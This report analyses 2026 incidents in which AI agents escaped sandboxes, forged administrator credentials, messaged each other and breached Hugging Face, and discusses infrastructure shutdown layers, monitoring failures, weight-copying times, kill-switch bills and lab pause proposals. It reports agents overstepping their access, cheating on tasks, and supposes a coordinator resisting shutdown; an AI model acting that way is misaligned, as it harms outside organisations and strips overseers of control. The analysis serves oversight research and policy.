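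Overzealousness therefore explains the most, and faulty tests help to explain when it led to harm. The evidence for a drive for power is much weaker, but that explanation should not be ruled out. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also had too many records to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to analyse them. METR warns that this model often adopted the agents' point of view and may have made them look better than they were.

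Researchers could test whether agents overstep their tasks because they are overzealous or because they want power by giving them solvable tasks and leaving unneeded credentials within reach. Overzealous agents should ignore the credentials, while agents that want power should take them. OpenAI is now training its models with rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This should prevent most such incidents if overzealousness is the main cause, but help much less if agents want access for its own sake.

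### Why zeal is dangerous in an agent that runs infrastructure

An agent can take power without wanting it, because access helps with almost any goal. Chan and colleagues discuss the Hugging Face incident as a case of lost oversight, and that description holds whatever the agents' motives were.

Suppose an AI coordinator has to keep a company's AI service running 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A security engineer suspects that something is wrong and starts to take the service offline for two hours. A coordinator that gives its target too much weight would treat the engineer as an obstacle. It might resist human control by moving the service to other machines or restoring the servers as fast as the engineer stops them, even if it had no goal of surviving or gaining power.

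The agents in July had to break into the systems they used. A coordinator that maintains a company's infrastructure would already have the credentials, and its unauthorised actions could look like routine maintenance. It would also be given many impossible tasks, because managers set deadlines nobody can meet and goals that contradict each other. An agent that never gives up is most useful on such tasks, but also most dangerous.

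Even if poor test design explains the behaviour, that isn't reassuring here either. Anthropic and AISI, two of the most safety-conscious organisations, misconfigured their own tests. Companies that deploy agents in ordinary business will presumably make such mistakes at least as often.

### Whether detection and artificial tests make the incidents less worrying

A sceptic can answer that people caught all of these agents, and that a company which tells an AI system to hack should expect it to hack.

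AISI's case best supports the reply about detection. Its monitoring raised an alarm on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI did worse, taking more than two months to understand what was going on after agents left their first messages for one another in training on May 12. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed the shared service on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on July 7, and the new message board appeared the next day.

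OpenAI's staff had therefore seen several of the signs without understanding them, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company apparently learned of the outside break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company found it in July because it searched for such incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

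OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the system on an incident it had already studied in detail, and the next one may look different. The system also depends on agents continuing to write down their plans.

The reply about hacking tests is partly right. The testers removed safeguards and asked the models to carry out attacks, and Anthropic set no limits on where the models could look. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell more than 100-fold in preliminary experiments. If 3% of runs had gone wrong before, fewer than 3 in 10,000 would with these protections. At a million runs a day, that could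 still mean nearly 300 incidents a day.

OpenAI's agents had begun to leave their sandboxes during tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On May 8, an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files, so it tried to break through to the internet. Four days later, an agent sent the first message to other agents, asking for a missing file of protein data. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a mock social media site that offered no way to set the time, so it gave itself administrator access and changed it. Hacking tests didn't create this behaviour, but they make it more frequent and more harmful.

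According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July agents were fairly easy to investigate afterwards because they discussed their plans in readable messages, wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, and rarely tried to hide from people.

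Kapoor and Narayanan see the incident as a sign that such problems become visible while they are still small. One of METR's investigators agrees in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot, but adds that it "might be the last one we get". Both could be right about the July incident, but they disagree about whether more capable agents would leave as much evidence.

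## Whether people can shut down the systems AI runs on

People who discover that AI agents are doing harm still have to stop them. Every agent runs on machines that somebody owns, so those who expect humans to keep control regard this backend as a final safeguard. But the backend has several layers, and each requires a different method of interruption. Some methods are quick and precise but depend on software that AI may help to run. Others work regardless of the software but shut down much more than the agents.

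### The layers of the backend

The table gives rough times for a well-run data centre whose staff already know what they want to stop.

| Layer | Who can stop it | Time needed | What a stop costs | What changes when AI operates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | The data centre's operator | Minutes | Everything in the building goes down, including other customers' services | Little, as long as people can reach the breakers |
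| Chips | The owner of the servers, or the cloud company that rents them out | Minutes | The chips sit idle while somebody keeps paying for them | AI may produce the reports on which chips are in use |
| Cluster scheduling | The engineers who run the cluster | Seconds to minutes | Jobs lose their work since the last save | AI could restart jobs that people have stopped |
| Networks | Network engineers | Seconds to minutes | Other services lose their connections, and staff may lose remote access | AI could open another route |
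| Credentials | The security team | Minutes, if it knows which ones to cancel | Every service that shares a cancelled credential fails | AI could issue new ones |
| Deployment pipelines | The engineers in charge of releases | Minutes | Urgent repairs have to wait too | AI could approve its own changes |
| Stored weights | Whoever manages the storage | Minutes, for the company's own copies | Products fail when they next try to load the model | AI could copy the weights elsewhere |

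Cutting the power is the hardest method for software to resist. An electricity company can't do it alone, because data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails. Somebody on site has to turn those off as well. Chip makers could limit growth over the following years by refusing to sell more chips, but the chips already installed would keep running.

The software layers let people stop one job or one agent while everything else continues. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, can end a single training run in seconds. But freezing a deployment pipeline blocks new versions while leaving the current one running, and cancelling a password may not end a session that is already open. An engineer may therefore have to act at several layers to stop one agent.

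Once AI operates these layers, engineers also depend on it to carry out their orders and report the result. If an agent maintains the scheduler, the message "job stopped" comes from software that the agent can change. People can check the physical layers more directly. A building's electricity meter shows whether thousands of chips are working, even if every log lists them as idle, but not what they are working on.

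### What OpenAI shut down in July

OpenAI had to use several of these controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On July 19, it began stopping the security tests still running. The next day, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. A container is an isolated package in which a program runs.

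OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It quarantined the weights of the research model responsible for most of the attack. The company did all this in software, without cutting power to any building.

The restart took much longer than the shutdown. OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. The largest planned training run and many jobs involving Astra, a model then in development, were still on hold on August 18. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

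The agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters by July 19, but the staff still managed to shut them out, which is good evidence that people can stop AI systems. The staff did this without interrupting the company's products, so they could turn off part of the backend without losing the rest.

The incident is weaker evidence about systems that resist shutdown. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention the agents trying to prevent it. Running the container service also wasn't part of the agents' job. If it had been, the people shutting the service down might have needed the agents' help to find out what else depended on it.

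### Where the computing power went

On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted the model to research environments with higher security. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while other models received 17.2% more. OpenAI calculates that this increase offset about 85% of the fall.

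For a 17.2% rise in the other models' computing power to replace 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra's, the other models must have started with almost three times as much as Astra (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2 ≈ 2.9). Out of every 100 units, Astra went from about 25 to 10, while the other models went from about 75 to 88. The total fell by only around 2%.

Companies have a strong reason to move computing power in this way. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day. Researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for computing power they could no longer devote to restricted work.

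Those who think control will last can point out that OpenAI restricted its most worrying model without stopping its other research. Managers are more likely to order a stop that disrupts little other work. But the same figures show that restricting one model does very little to limit AI development as a whole. If researchers use the freed chips to improve training methods, some of those improvements may later go into the restricted model or its successor.

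The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. They measure which models used the chips, not how much progress researchers made, and the substitute work may have been less valuable. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution. It concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what happens to computing power when new controls take effect.

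### When nobody notices in time

Being able to shut down the systems AI runs on helps only if people know when to do it. The agents behind the July incident left their first message for one another on May 12, 69 days before OpenAI shut down the container service. If staff had understood that message, they could have stopped the training run the same afternoon.

Chin and colleagues describe several ways a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening can fail. The information may arrive late or distorted, the people in charge may be unable to decide, or they may act at the wrong time or in the wrong place. In May and June, some OpenAI staff noticed odd behaviour, but the people who later had to respond didn't know what it meant.

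OpenAI tried to fix this in August. Its new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

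*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an automatic shutdown that failed a month later. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and an employee confirmed seeing it three minutes after that. An automatic stop should have followed, but training continued until staff ended the run by hand, about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

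The agent was working on a search task and seems to have acted only to answer its question, so the delay did little harm. The delay still matters because OpenAI had designed these controls after the worst incident in its history and had strong reason to make them work. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape the company had reported since announcing its new security measures on August 18.

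OpenAI then stopped all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, its second such pause in less than three months. In October it resumed training and internal use with tighter security and no internet access for frontier models in training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Both times, people could stop the work once they decided to, but the delay between the first sign of trouble and the stop was a weakness.

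OpenAI aims for severe problems to eventually trigger a fully automatic shutdown, without waiting for a person to act. That would help against agents that work faster than people can read. But an automatic switch is also software that can fail, and many false alarms would give its owners a reason to disable it.

### When too much depends on the system

People may also notice a problem but hesitate to shut a system down because doing so would cause too much damage. NoCrash, a company that sells monitoring for automated workflows, reports in *OpenAI outage on October 7, 2026* (2026) that OpenAI's services went down at 05:32 UTC that day and recovered at 11:54. The outage lasted 6 hours and 22 minutes, almost nine times the downtime that a service promising 99.9% availability can have in a month.

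NoCrash points out that many customers would have had no warning. A workflow that calls an AI model can stop producing results, and its owner may first hear about it from a client whose report never arrived. The company has an interest in making outages sound alarming, but its account is plausible, because a business that doesn't know which of its processes use a model can't predict what shutting the model down would break.

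The more a company depends on its AI agents, the harder it is to justify shutting them down, even if the switch works perfectly. Suppose an alarm goes off, and ignoring a real incident would cost $100 million. If a shutdown costs $1 million, it makes sense whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1%. If the company comes to rely on its agents so heavily that a shutdown costs $20 million, the chance has to exceed 20%. The manager then needs far stronger evidence before acting, and waiting for that evidence gives the agents more time.

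A shutdown can also disable the tools people need to repair the system. On October 4, 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and took its services offline for about six hours. A checking program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Santosh Janardhan, then a vice-president in charge of Facebook's infrastructure, explained afterwards that the failure had also broken many of the internal tools engineers normally used to investigate outages. Their separate emergency network was down too, so engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures meant to keep intruders out slowed them down.

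No AI caused that outage, and the engineers who arrived on site knew how the system worked. A company that had left its infrastructure to agents for several years might send people who had never repaired it. OpenAI's researchers already ask their colleagues for less technical help because agents solve more of their problems. This saves time, but fewer people practise the skills they would need if the agents were switched off.

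A partial stop can reduce the damage. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of ways to pull back a model after release and treats emergency shutdown as a case that needs separate consideration. A company might slow a model down, remove its access to certain tools or limit who can use it. These measures are less disruptive than a shutdown, so people can use them on weaker evidence, but they leave a dangerous system running.

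### When copies run elsewhere

A company can stop only the copies of a model that it can reach. The leading companies run their models in data centres around the world, with enough redundancy that no single failure takes the service down. That redundancy would also make a complete shutdown harder. Stan, citing a Bloomberg article, reports that a company may not control all of those data centres, in which case it would need the cloud providers' cooperation.

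Open-weight models are harder to shut down because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer can delete its own copy and withdraw the licence, but neither step removes the file from anyone else's computer. The same is true of leaked weights. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly, and Meta couldn't get them back.

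OpenAI wrote in August that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities comparable to those its own agents had used in July. Once such models are available for download, a shutdown switch at OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop them.

Every copy of an AI system needs chips and electricity. The largest models won't run on an ordinary laptop, and a cloud company can close the account of anyone who misuses its servers. If anyone can download a model, the copies can't be recalled, but people can stop a particular copy if they find the machine it runs on and either the machine's owner cooperates or a court orders it. This is much harder if there are thousands of owners in dozens of countries, or if the owner wants the system to keep running.

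Chan and colleagues worry that more capable agents might spread outside their operators' infrastructure, as copies that no human owner has chosen to run. An agent would first have to get hold of the weights. If they take up one terabyte, copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so an agent with access could have finished many times over in the two and a half hours that OpenAI needed in September. A company that limits outgoing traffic from its weight storage to 100 megabits per second would stretch this to 22 hours. The company can set such a limit without understanding the agent's motives, and it gives slow human responders a realistic chance of stopping the copying.

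Proposed laws deal mainly with developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that build the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The July break-in began in a security test, so this exemption, read broadly, could cover the kind of incident that prompted the bill.

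The bill had still not passed in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to approve it before the end of the session (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A rival proposal from Senator John Kennedy would leave the companies in control of the switch. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Because the backend has several layers, an order to "shut down the model" could mean ending one training run, cutting off every customer or locking away the weights, which would have very different consequences.

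### Why rolling back is harder than switching off

Switching a system off stops it, while rolling it back means replacing it with an earlier version and continuing from there. To roll a system back, people have to know roughly when the fault began, have a working copy from before then, and be able to reverse whatever the faulty version did.

Operators can restore an old version of a program within minutes, but the effects of the faulty version may remain. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally. Technicians had to repair them one by one, which took days. If a faulty AI agent has sent emails, published passwords or altered customer records, restoring its earlier code won't undo that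 either.

The earlier version may also contain the weakness that caused the trouble. When OpenAI rebuilt its agents' shared service in early July, staff cancelled the agents' credentials and tightened access, but repaired only the faults they knew about. By July 8, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet through the service.

AI-run development makes it harder to find a clean version of a system to restore. In the login service, agents gradually widened one another's permissions over a year. If the company keeps backups for 90 days, every backup already includes widened permissions. A copy from before the changes began would be free of them but would also lack a year of security fixes. A team whose agents make 800 changes a day would lose 5,600 changes by going back one week, and would have to work out which ones it still needed.

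Models are even harder to roll back than ordinary software. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can return to one if something goes wrong. But nobody can tell from the weights when an unwanted behaviour began. OpenAI found that some of the behaviour behind the July incident had grown more common over a whole training run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that after the September escape, the company abandoned training of the model involved and planned a new run with more work on alignment. A new run avoids having to choose a checkpoint, but it repeats the cost of training and could produce the same behaviour if its cause remains.

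### Restoring a service without AI

Suppose a company has shut down every AI agent that maintains its infrastructure and wants to restart its main service. Its staff need credentials that work while the login service is down, and instructions they can read without asking a model. They need to know which programs to start first, since the database and the login service may each depend on the other. They also need a version of the software that they trust, and enough people to monitor it once it is running.

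Facebook's engineers had practised some of this in regular "storm" drills, in which they took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. Janardhan credited the drills with helping the company restart carefully in 2021, when turning everything on at once could have caused new crashes and sudden surges in power use. But Facebook had never rehearsed losing its whole global network. A company that drills for the failure of one AI agent may be similarly unprepared to lose all of them.

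People who think the backend will stay controllable usually recommend separate credentials, isolated environments, staged deployment and rehearsed manual operation. OpenAI's published accounts of its own measures give some idea of how far it has implemented each one.

After agents forged administrator credentials in July, OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them. This limits the access a misbehaving agent can gain. TechSpot also reports that another OpenAI model published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. People who might have to shut such agents down need emergency credentials that the agents can't read or issue.

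Isolation has improved in stages. OpenAI designed its August controls so that breaking one wouldn't be enough to give an agent internet access, but the September agent still got out through a gap in the network restrictions. The later ban on internet access for frontier training is simpler and probably easier to verify, but it can't be applied to agents that have to deal with customers or maintain a live service.

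Staged deployment is also in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. This protects customers from a model that misbehaves in testing. It did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents reached outside systems during the research stage, before the release of the model most of them ran on.

Of the abilities a shutdown would require, people's ability to run the infrastructure manually has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI's accounts of its new measures describe automated attacks on its own defences and clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but they don't mention an exercise in which people operate the infrastructure without AI. The company is instead relying more on AI for security, and expects models to do most of that work soon, including defending against other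 models. If it then had to shut down all its models at once, it would lose much of its protection against outside attackers, who would still have their own models.

Governments could ask for such exercises. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18 that calls for a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular checks, according to Stan. OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days later, which suggests that the checks may matter more than the switch. In a thorough check, staff would confirm that a training run ends on command. They would also withdraw the agents' credentials on an ordinary working day, restore one important service from a backup and make a small repair to it by hand, timing each step.

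## Whether developers and governments would slow down in time

A company that can stop its AI systems may still decide not to, because its competitors would keep going. OpenAI paused training in July after an attack. Slowing down before anything goes wrong is harder to justify, because it hurts the company immediately and the company may never find out whether the danger was real.

### A game with two developers

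Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game theory problem in which two parties each do what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose developers A and B can each pause or continue. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
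|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developer A gains a point by continuing, whatever developer B does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each developer still gains by breaking it.

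Verification can make a promise to pause worth keeping. Suppose each developer has a chance *q* of catching the other cheating early enough to resume work without falling behind. A cheat who is caught is back in the race and gets 1 point, while one who isn't caught gets 4, so cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average. An honest pause is worth 3, so it is the better choice when *q* is above one third. If a sole lead were worth 10 points instead of 4, *q* would have to be above about 78%. Inspectors therefore need to be better at catching cheats when the lead is more valuable, and catching a cheat late does little good because the cheat already has the lead.

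A government could also change the payoffs by fining developers that continued. If the fine were worth two points, pausing would be the better choice whatever the other developer did. To impose it, the government would have to know who was continuing.

Developers may also value winning less than the table assumes. If A thinks that racing ahead alone could mean losing control of its own systems, it might value a sole lead at 2. A would then prefer pausing together to winning alone, but would still rather continue than be the only one to pause. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, so it mainly needs reassurance that B will pause. The leading companies' public statements fit this version of the game better, although a company that wanted to win whatever the risk would have good reason to make the same statements.

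### What a joint pause would require

In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than several pausing together. Another company would take the lead, and the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing still wouldn't happen. If the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime, everyone could be less safe.

Anthropic sets demanding conditions for a meaningful pause. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This commitment doesn't require the company to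 slow down until somebody builds the means of verification, which Anthropic has promised to help with.

Verifying a pause in AI development is harder than verifying most arms agreements. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other purposes. An electricity meter can't show whether chips are training a new model or serving customers.

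Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, as an example of successful verification. Such arrangements took decades to build, but by some extrapolations AI will be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. The treaty is also a mixed precedent, because the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

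Some people would pause AI research before these conditions are met. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would do so as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If China refused a deal, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing that lead.

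Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He does want to slow development down. He and Lifland disagree largely about how much time safety research needs, which nobody can reliably estimate.

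### What the companies have given up

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had been due in October and was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. These covered two things that matter a great deal in an agent that works unsupervised: whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

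The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back a finished model on safety grounds. But the delay was short. Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that cancels a release can also still use the model in its own research.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. As Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

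Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though this may be slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the models they already have, so most of the work toward more capable AI continues. The postponement can therefore be costly for Anthropic's business without slowing AI development much.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. That is a longer delay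 than the six-week postponement would produce, because the wait applies to every new frontier model and delays when each one can start speeding up research.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude absurdly short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and the dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

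### What they have proposed

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, is evidence of concern inside the companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying in a statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

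Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His November essay outlines a law that would require developers to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside each company. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use. A significantly more capable model could help to improve its successors only after a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially".

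The waiting period would directly limit the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. However quick training became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, each helping to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. The limit matters little while training a frontier model takes three months or more, but it would matter a great deal if new generations began to arrive every few weeks.

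Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate is very uncertain and rests on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that none of them counted. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Companies would find it harder to avoid such a limit by moving chips from one model to another, as OpenAI's researchers seem to have done in August.

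On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control to it, and call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

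They want to use perplexity as one way of judging when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it as a shared measure a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

*pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum covers all *N* tokens in a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and developers can compare results if they use the same text and count tokens the same way. But perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at running experiments without improving its predictions of ordinary text,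 so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more capable agent.

OpenAI would use other tests, starting with whether a model's behaviour can still be monitored. It has not yet set a threshold for this test or explained what a developer would have to do to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI reasons that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, but if several adopted the same rules, each would know what its rivals had to do. This resembles the version of the game in which developers mainly need reassurance.

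### Evidence that the race continues

In September, OpenAI reported strong progress towards its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but acknowledged that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also saw a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need them for defence. Each developer can make this argument for as long as the others keep building dangerous systems, and if they all act on it, none of them will slow down.

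The companies also have growing obligations to investors. On September 29, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei published his plan for legislation. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he also expects public shareholders to make it harder to show restraint.

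Amodei accepts that leading the race speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leader can also pull competitors towards better safety practices, because they want the same recruits and customers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that leading encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence too, and that Anthropic's own safety standards are still far too low.

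### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Another objection is that the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but it could put a start-up out of business.

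This objection is stronger against mandatory tests, which a small company may struggle to pay for, than against a waiting period for significantly more capable frontier models. The waiting period mainly restricts whoever is in front and gives the companies behind time to catch up. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers from the costly requirements if their models were well behind the frontier.

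Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, also distrusts Anthropic's motives but reaches the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic should not set the pace of the race because it is winning. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and thinks a handful of unrestrained companies racing for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes. If the companies' motives are suspect, their voluntary promises also deserve less trust, which strengthens the case for outside regulation.

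### What the law requires inside AI companies

Many AI rules apply when a company releases a product, but automated AI research happens before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws and proposals from 2025 treat AI systems that only their developer uses. The table shows the rules as of January 2026 under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, which sets out how signatories can comply.

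| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covered if "extensive", which the law doesn't define | The same, for models with a link to New York | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Regular reporting | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | A high-level description of safety processes; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
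| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of a model's life |
| Help for regulators | Protection for some whistleblowers, but no register of developers | A register of developers, but no protection for whistleblowers | Power to request further documents |

Both state laws apply these internal-use rules to large frontier developers. These developers must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They have 24 hours to report an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury.

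Kwon and Casper find that a company can often decide for itself when the rules apply. Engineers may try a new model on a few tasks and gradually come to depend on it, so there is no clear moment when testing becomes "extensive" use. The EU exempts systems built only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify, but the exemption's boundaries are untested.

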